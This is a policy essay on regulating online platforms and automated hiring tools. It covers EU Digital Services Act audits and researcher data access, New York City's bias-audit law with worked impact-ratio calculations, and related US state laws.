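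The December case against Meta is about scam advertisements, a risk that the company had identified itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Facebook and Instagram users saw such advertisements billions of times. The Commission says that Meta did not sufficiently assess known tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures who appear to recommend an investment, and that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. In a separate preliminary finding, about children under 13, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary".

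Both final decisions concern online shops, probably partly because a regulator can buy a toy, have a laboratory test it and prove that it is illegal. In the TikTok case, the Commission has to prove that a sequence of legal videos creates a risk, which will be harder to defend in court.

### Can a paid auditor be independent?

A platform chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA limits the resulting conflict of interest in three ways. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to what it audits in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But a platform can replace an auditor whose opinion it dislikes.

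X replaced its auditor after a critical report. In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but could not produce that assessment. It then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert regards this as a sign that auditors depend too heavily on the platforms.

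BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to judge compliance with a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The group says the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the firms are also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

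The first reason is weak, because an auditor could give an opinion on the available evidence and state its limits. FTI did this without any obvious difficulty. Withholding an opinion also means there is no audit conclusion where one would be most useful. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission has since issued final or preliminary findings that all four breached those duties.

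Research on financial audits is mixed on whether companies can influence the auditors they pay. Clive Lennox, in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002), who studied American companies in financial trouble, found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services for a client were less willing to warn that it might fail. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation keeps auditors honest.

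That fear is probably weaker under the DSA. Investors can lose money and sue when a financial auditor misses a fraud, but a teenager with a harmful feed is very unlikely to sue TikTok's auditor. Platforms also have few firms to choose from. ECMI, a capital markets research institute, cites a 2024 Commission analysis that found that the four largest firms dominate the EU's financial audit market. A rule that bars a firm from auditing a client it has recently advised narrows the choice further.

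The auditors' best reply is that they gave nearly every platform a negative overall opinion in both rounds. Pornhub kept FTI after its first negative opinion and got another. The auditors can also fairly say that the Commission has given them no benchmarks for a good risk assessment. However, most of their negative conclusions concern breaches that are cheap to fix, and the published reports make it hard to check their work. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes the reports as hundreds upon hundreds of repetitive pages.

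This evidence only partly supports the criticism that auditors approve weak work. Auditors seldom pass platforms on the risk duties without comment, but their comments are mostly about paperwork, and they often decline to judge the most contested cases.

The best evidence on how to make audits more accurate comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report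 that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The Commission could assign auditors from an approved list and bill the platform, much as Ofcom can with its skilled persons, but lawmakers would first have to amend Article 37. It could act sooner by issuing guidance that an investigation is not a sufficient reason for an auditor to withhold an opinion. Lawmakers could also copy an American rule on financial audits. When a listed company changes auditors, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who then writes a letter stating whether the company's account is accurate.

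Someone else could check the Indian auditors' readings by measuring the same chimney again. An auditor of TikTok's feed needs a measure that others can check in the same way, such as the share of teenagers who see more than a fixed number of similar videos. Until the Commission requires platforms to report such figures, even an auditor with no reason to please the platform would have little to check except its paperwork.

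## Requiring bias audits of hiring systems

New York City already requires employers to publish a figure that others can check. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred them from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared, within the past year, how often it favours candidates of each sex and race. The auditor needs only the totals for each group and does not have to rate vague risks. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders cannot tell how many were required to.

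### What the law requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if a computer derived at least part of the method from data. Software that only executes rules people wrote falls outside it, as does software that merely transcribes interviews. The output must also carry enough weight, which it does if the employer:

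- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer that bases 50% of its hiring decision on the software's score and 50% on an interview does not need an audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's share to 51%.

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the DSA.

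Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

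### Calculating the impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool picks 120 of 400 men for interview (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%). The men's ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories, and again for each combination of sex and category, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report that group's size and selection rate.

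When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. This method can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 70 scorers, 50 men and 20 women, women get interviews at 40% of the men's rate.

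US federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule": they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose selection rates fall below the threshold can still defend a hiring criterion by showing that the job requires it.

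Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In one of the city's hypothetical examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it.

The 0.73 in the example is below four-fifths, but it could still be an accident. To check, take the selection rate for everyone, 186 of 700 or 26.6%, and calculate

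*z* = (0.30 − 0.22) / √[0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)] ≈ 2.4

If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96.

The ratio and the *z* value can disagree:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 7 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
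| 120 of 400 | 66 of 300 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The first employer's ratio is below four-fifths, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. The third employer's ratio is well above four-fifths, yet its tool almost certainly selects women less often. The law doesn't require *z*, but readers can calculate it from the published numbers.

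### How pooling hides one employer

Most employers rent their hiring software, and the city lets the vendor's customers combine their data in one audit. Suppose the employer with the 0.73 ratio does this with four others:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 |
| Four other employers | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 510 of 1,700 (30%) | 1.00 |
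| All five | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 576 of 2,000 (28.8%) | 0.96 |

The first employer may publish the 0.96 figure because it contributed its own data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data.

Pooling different jobs can also hide disparities within each job. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for engineering jobs, and 20% of men and 40% of women for nursing jobs. If as many men apply for engineering as for nursing, and the same is true of women, the combined ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing combined ratios from ratios for each position.

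Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. They thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers does help small employers, whose own numbers are too low to show much. The city could keep that benefit by requiring each employer to publish its own ratio beside the pooled one.

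Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports did so. At least one of these audits used applicant scores generated by a random-number function, so its results gave no information about the tool.

### Few audits, and no way to interpret silence

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). After the researchers verified the results and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

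The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently.

These figures can't be used to work out how many employers broke the law. If 20 of the 267 used software that the law covers, 70% of them complied, but if 200 did, only 7% complied. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has nothing to audit, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, including that the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has paid for an audit and kept it private.

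Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law on AI hiring tools applies to them, and nobody has to approve the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers have given up the tools. This may protect applicants from a biased tool, or it may mean that they are judged by a biased recruiter whose decisions nobody audits.

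The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers itself exempt, why. An employer's silence would then be informative, and a false statement would itself be a breach.

The published audits are probably not typical either. In the Cornell sample, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

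Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits in 44 reports, covering July 2023 to early November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and the ratios are independent, an audit with 23 ratios has about a 42% chance of including at least one low ratio. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

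### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 during the law's first two years "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

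The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. The department had taken the companies' names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

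Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller disagreed. The department blamed its reliance on complaints on a lack of resources, which suggests that it doesn't think the law prevents it from investigating without them. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and have employers demonstrate their tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Better handling of complaints will probably achieve little, because applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

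### Colorado drops the harder duties

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to manage the risks of AI systems used in important decisions and to assess the systems' impact, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. Lawmakers postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

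The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require bias audits. It covers hiring, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A tool is covered if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer that gives a score 50% of the weight could not avoid coverage as it can in New York.

Employers must tell applicants about the tool beforehand and explain its role in any rejection within 30 days. The rejected applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". None of these duties requires an employer to compare how the tool treats men and women. Discrimination law still applies, and the Act voids contract terms that would make a vendor or employer cover liability for the other's discrimination.

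Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the attorney general's department would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law has been suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. However, the attorney general's October draft rules kept the January start date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated that date as firm in late November.

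Other states have also stopped short of New York's published audits:

| Law | Start | What employers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois employment law | 1 January 2026 | Tell workers and applicants about AI in employment decisions, and not use it in ways that discriminate |
| Connecticut AI law | 1 October 2026 | State in formal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Explain tools that decide without human involvement, and normally offer an opt-out or a human appeal |

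AI Law Tracker lists the Illinois law as in force, and Mills describes the Connecticut duty. Zweifel-Keegan explains that under California's rules, an employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if its tool only assesses whether applicants can do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants this exemption has a good reason to test its tool, though it could keep the results to itself.

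### Employers' objections

Employers complain about cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the publication of the final rules and the start of the first duties. The request is reasonable because the final rules may appear only shortly before the law takes effect.

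The cost objection is weaker against New York's audits because the calculation is simple division and one audit can serve many of a vendor's customers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the work. Calculating a separate ratio for each employer should add little to the cost if the vendor already holds each customer's data.

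Employers can more reasonably object that publishing audit results exposes them to lawsuits. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 gives rejected applicants evidence against it, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Legislators could give employers that publish promptly a short period to fix a tool without extra penalties. Complete immunity would go too far, because applicants could no longer use the published results as evidence.

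The most serious practical objection is that employers often don't know applicants' race or sex. Many don't record it, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and applicants can decline to give it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for most.

Suppose 100 people of unknown sex also applied to the employer in the example. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all 100 belong to one group and that the tool either rejected or selected them all. If all 100 were women, the women's selection rate would be 66/400 if the tool rejected them and 166/400 if it selected them, which is 0.55 to 1.38 times the men's rate of 30%. The published ratio of 0.73 could therefore be seriously wrong in either direction, although such extremes are unlikely.

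Employers could reduce the gap by asking for the information on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. Audits could also report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. That count would rule out the highest figures but leave a wide range. If the tool selected 25 of the 100, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.52 times the men's (if those 25 were men and the other 75 women) to 1.11 times (if the 25 were women and the other 75 men).

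Where too much data is still missing, an auditor could run CVs that are identical except for the names through the tool. Unlike using random numbers, this would at least test the software.

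## Opening platform data to researchers

New York's lawmakers chose the one question that a bias audit must cover. Independent researchers can study questions that no lawmaker thought of, such as what a feed shows people recovering from an eating disorder, but they often need the platform's data to do so. Some platforms used to supply it voluntarily. Twitter let thousands of academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free through an API, an interface that lets software request data. Meta offered CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

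X, formerly Twitter, had ended free academic access by the end of 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects between April and November 2023 because of X's new prices. Those who later regained access could not make up the lost time, because much of the disinformation and hate speech they study disappears within weeks.

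A company that voluntarily shares data with researchers can stop when the findings become embarrassing. Article 40 of the DSA therefore requires very large platforms to provide data.

### Two routes

Article 40 treats data that anyone can see on the service differently from data that only the company has:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, comments, view counts | Results of feed experiments, moderation records |
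| Who can apply | Any qualified researcher, including one at a non-profit group | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is based |
| Duty to publish results free of charge | No | Yes |
| In use since | August 2023, for the first platforms | 29 October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers can live outside the EU, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated together with ChatGPT in August 2026, come under the same duties four months after they receive formal notice.

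The route for public data is simpler, but it lets a platform judge applications from its own critics. The second route gives that decision to a public authority. The Commission set out the procedure in July 2025 in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that supplements the DSA.

### A request for TikTok's experiments

A researcher at a Dutch university might want to know whether "dispersion", TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes, works. TikTok's risk assessment doesn't answer this, but the company's own experiments might. The *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, quotes the delegated act's list of what researchers may request. The list includes the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on randomly chosen users.

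The application would go through these steps, most of which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe:

1. **Look in the catalogue.** TikTok should publish a catalogue of the data it holds, especially data on the risks in its annual assessment. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for things it doesn't list.
2. **Write the research plan.** The researcher asks for every dispersion experiment from 2024 and 2025, with its dates, the number of accounts in each group, the change TikTok made and the results, separately for adults and minors. The plan has to explain why public data would not be enough.
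3. **Prepare the security documents.** These cover where the data will be stored, who can open it and when the university will delete it. A request for personal data will often also need a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of what could go wrong for the people in the data.
4. **Apply through the EU's online portal.** The researcher can apply to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to Ireland, where TikTok is based. Applying directly to Ireland is also possible, but Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start at home.
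5. **Wait for the Irish decision.** The coordinator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain why it can't. It can take longer if it gives a reason and a new date.
6. **The coordinator sends TikTok a "reasoned request".** This states which data TikTok must provide, and how. The portal publishes an overview.
7. **TikTok can object within 15 days.** It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
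8. **TikTok can ask for mediation.** This can take up to 40 working days. The coordinator doesn't have to take part or accept the outcome.
9. **TikTok delivers the data.** It may send files or open an interface. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure environment, in which the researcher can analyse the data but not take it away. TikTok must also supply the documentation needed to understand it.

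Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, adds up the time limits (80 + 15 + 15 + 40) and gets 150 working days, or 30 weeks. An application submitted at the start of December 2026 might produce data in July 2027 if nobody takes extra time. A three-year doctoral project would have used about a fifth of its funding by then.

The second step may be the hardest, because the researcher has to specify data without knowing what exists. Van de Kerkhof warns of a "data standoff", in which TikTok can say it has no such data and neither the researcher nor the coordinator can easily check. The Dutch researcher could reduce this risk by asking first for a list of all dispersion experiments and then for the results of particular ones, though this would require a second application. The Irish coordinator could also use its separate right to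 data under Article 40(1) to find out what TikTok has.

### 602 planned applications, 49 real ones

Before the procedure opened, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers, reached through research networks and their contacts. Of these, 103 planned to apply within the first year. They expected to submit 602 applications between them, 448 of them within six months.

By 19 May 2026, more than six months after applications opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the number that the 103 survey respondents alone had planned to submit. Saying in a survey that one will apply is much easier than applying, which takes weeks of work for a single platform. Respondents most often named funding as an obstacle (58%), followed by the application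 process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). Only 39% had access to a secure environment for sensitive data.

*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that, in May, a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access but national regulators were getting closer. On 16 September, Bruns wrote in notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that no applications had been approved. No coordinator appears to have announced any approvals since.

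The normal timetable of a new procedure does not fully explain this, because even an application that arrived on 19 May reached the 80-working-day limit around 10 September. By the time of the lecture, the coordinators must have rejected or extended all 49 applications, except any that had been withdrawn. Weller described several rounds of questions before a coordinator considers approval. Some of this care is reasonable, because a leak from the first project would damage all the later ones. But Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of the survey, so a slow procedure there affects most researchers.

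Coordinators could handle low-risk requests separately. TikTok's experiment results are totals for large groups, and someone who stole them would learn nothing about any individual. A request for totals could have a 30-day limit and a two-page security plan, which would leave staff more time for requests that involve individual viewing histories.

### X loses €120 million

On the public route, the platform decides, and X shows how badly that can go. The Commission fined it in December 2025 for three breaches:

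| Breach | What X did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Paid badges | Called accounts "verified" without reliably checking who ran them | €45 million |
| Advertising archive | Offered a slow, unreliable archive that people could not search by several criteria at once | €35 million |
| Public data for researchers | Charged for access, rejected eligible applicants, gave too little data and banned scraping | €40 million |

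When the duty took effect for X in August 2023, the company offered researchers the same paid API as businesses. It later told the Commission that researchers could also have applied by email, but it had never told them about the address. The API cost $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million. If people post 300 million times a day, which fits the Commission's estimate of several hundred million, 10,000 posts cover about three seconds of activity on X and a million cover about five minutes.

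X opened an application form for researchers in November 2023. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had admitted 12 researchers in total. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, found an acceptance rate of 4.7% for that month in a partly redacted copy of the Commission's decision that members of the US Congress had published. X had told the Commission that three employees assessed the applications part-time.

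X rejected many applications because of how it read one word in Article 40(12), which covers researchers who use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X's internal instructions underlined "solely", and the company took it to exclude projects that extended beyond Europe. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who collects posts about elections in many countries, some of them in the EU, to study foreign influence campaigns. X could have rejected this project for the researcher's location, for its focus on how people use X rather than how X works, and for including countries outside the EU. The Commission held that none of these is a valid reason. A study of a European risk may need to make comparisons with other countries.

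X gave the researchers it accepted access to a million posts a month, a tenth of the old free allowance, normally for about six months. One researcher who asked for access until September 2026 got it only until June 2024. The Commission objected to both limits in its preliminary findings, but its final decision upheld only the objection to the amount of data.

X argued that it had acted in good faith, that the law was vague and that the Commission had given no guidance. X has a point about vagueness, since the DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" data. The Commission counted the law's novelty in X's favour when it set the fine. But an unclear definition can't explain why X took more than a month to answer some applicants while giving them two weeks to answer its own questions.

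The €40 million fine (about $46 million) is large compared with what X could earn from researchers. At $5,000 a month, X would have to sell roughly 760 one-year subscriptions to make that much. A company that charged researchers only for the revenue would now stop, but one that wanted to avoid unwelcome findings might still accept the fine.

### The action plan and the courts

In the action plan the Commission accepted in July 2026, X promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and change its terms so they no longer forbid these researchers from scraping public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

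Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has only agreed not to prohibit scraping by contract and could still block researchers' software. Under the December decision, researchers who meet the conditions don't need to ask before they scrape, but anyone X blocks would have to prove their eligibility to regain access. X also promised "appropriate volumes of data" but didn't say how much that is.

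X has asked the court to annul the fine. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side. If X wins on the researcher data issue, the Commission will lose its only final ruling on what Article 40(12) requires, and other platforms will have less reason to follow it.

Researchers have also sued X themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered the company to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, immediate access to public data about Germany's federal election later that month. X objected, and the dispute continued until after the election. Early in 2026 the group won a second case in Berlin, about Hungary's parliamentary election.

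A court that can act within weeks is much more useful for studying an election than a Commission case that takes two years. But as Peers notes, the EU's own courts haven't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA against a platform, so judges elsewhere may dismiss researchers' claims. According to Marsh and Seiling, it is also unclear where a researcher should challenge a wrongful rejection on the public route. The Commission could help by confirming that researchers can sue, or by creating a fast appeal to the national coordinator.

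### What the official tools leave out

Researchers who get access may not get the data they need. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used a platform's existing access programme, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received some and nine received none. The sample is tiny, and the survey doesn't show whether their requests were reasonable.

During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, Bekavac and Palmieri ran artificial accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post the platforms sent to those accounts, along with the accompanying technical information. They then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's official research tools to measure the gap between the two sets of data.

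- Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers.
- Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. For political posts the rate was about twice as high.
- TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236. The missing items included labels from moderators and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach.
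- New posts took up to four days to appear, so Instagram stories, which vanish after 24 hours, never did.

These gaps can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose 10,000 posts reach users during a campaign, and the platform later removes 300 of them for inciting violence, after they have had millions of views. A researcher who collects the posts a month later finds only the 9,700 harmless ones and concludes that the feed contained no incitement. The moderators may have done their job, but the study was meant to measure what users saw before the posts were removed.

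The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. AliExpress had avoided such a finding that June by making binding promises. A ruling against Meta or TikTok would be more valuable if it covered the completeness of the data as well as the application forms. Bekavac and Palmieri suggest that the auditor who will check X's action plan repeat their test and compare what the API delivers with what users see. Otherwise the auditor could approve the plan because the access procedure is efficient, even if researchers receive only half the posts.

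### Privacy, secrets and the meaning of "data"

Platforms object that their data are sensitive and that researchers will handle them carelessly. For public posts on X, the privacy argument is unconvincing because X sold the same access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri add that an entire industry sells social media data to companies. Payment does not protect the people who wrote the posts, whereas researchers seeking access under Article 40(12) must show how they will keep the data safe.

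The argument is much stronger for non-public data. Someone's viewing history can reveal an illness or sexual orientation they have never posted about, and removing their name may not be enough to hide their identity. To address this risk, the delegated act lets the coordinator require a secure environment or a confidentiality agreement, or limit the request to less detailed data. In the Irish survey, 57% of researchers expected to ask for anonymous data about individuals and 34% for data that identified people directly, so coordinators will have to make these judgments often.

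Van de Kerkhof criticises the safeguards because universities anywhere in the world can apply, including in countries where the government can pressure them to hand over data. An earlier draft would have required coordinators to consult a data protection authority, but the final version makes this optional. Requiring consultation for every application would further slow a procedure that is already too slow. A sensible compromise would be to require it only when identifiable data would leave the EU for a country whose privacy law the Commission hasn't recognised as adequate, and to keep such data in a secure environment inside the EU whenever possible.

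Trade secrets need a different answer because a platform's experiments do have commercial value. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but may justify making it more secure. In the TikTok example, the coordinator could let the researcher publish how many teenagers each version of dispersion protected but keep the exact settings confidential.

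A platform can also avoid sharing data by defining "data" narrowly, since neither the DSA nor the delegated act gives a general definition. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) examined ten submissions that platforms made while the Commission was drafting the delegated act, and the catalogues that platforms published from November 2025. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw datasets of numbers, while X objected to giving access to raw data, so researchers would have had very little left to request if both views had prevailed.

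Meta argued that it should not have to create data it doesn't already have. This is the most reasonable objection, because building new measurement software can be expensive, but its strength depends on what counts as creating data. Suppose TikTok has logs of every video its test groups saw but never counted how many users got long runs of diet videos. An engineer could write a query to count them in an afternoon, so a coordinator should treat the result as data TikTok already has. If TikTok never kept the logs, the researcher can't get the count.

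Internal documents are another borderline case. A researcher might learn more from a memo in which engineers explain why they rejected a safer feed than from a million rows of viewing figures. Annabell notes that the delegated act's introduction includes internal documentation among its examples, but van de Kerkhof considered it unclear whether researchers can get internal policy documents or information that a platform has inferred about its users. The first decisions on such requests will be very important.

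The catalogues give an early idea of how platforms interpret the rules. Zalando's was the broadest in Annabell's comparison and included A/B tests and moderation documents. Meta and Google mostly listed existing datasets and APIs. Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. Since the catalogues are supposed to cover the risks a platform has reported, a coordinator could start by comparing each one with that platform's risk assessment. If TikTok reports "Concentrated Content" as a risk and cites dispersion as the remedy, its catalogue should list the data it used to judge whether dispersion works.

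### British and American plans

Researchers in Britain can use the EU's routes to study risks in the EU, but they have no equivalent right to data about risks at home. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create one for research into online safety. The taskforce that proposed a safe harbour for scraping also wants an independent intermediary, with statutory powers, to supply researchers with platform data that they can't collect themselves.

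Such a body could develop the expertise that a coordinator in a small country has trouble hiring, and researchers' access would not depend on where a platform has its European office. But it doesn't exist yet, and Boutopoulou writes that the government still has to settle its governance, funding and technical design. The taskforce therefore proposes to improve data donation in the meantime, first by standardising the files that platforms give their users and later by letting people share their data continuously. These improvements could come sooner, but donated data can't show how many people were in TikTok's test groups or what TikTok concluded from the tests.

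Britain could also learn from the EU's delays. A deadline that the authority can extend indefinitely makes it hard for researchers to plan. A new law could set a maximum extension and treat silence as approval for requests that involve no personal data.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the US bill with a safe harbour for testers, has also covered data that only platforms hold. Under its 2023 version, the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, would have reviewed projects, and platforms would have had to supply data to those it approved. This resembles Article 40(4), except that scientists used to judging proposals would vet the projects, rather than a media or telecoms regulator. Senators first proposed the bill in 2021, and Congress has not passed any version of it.

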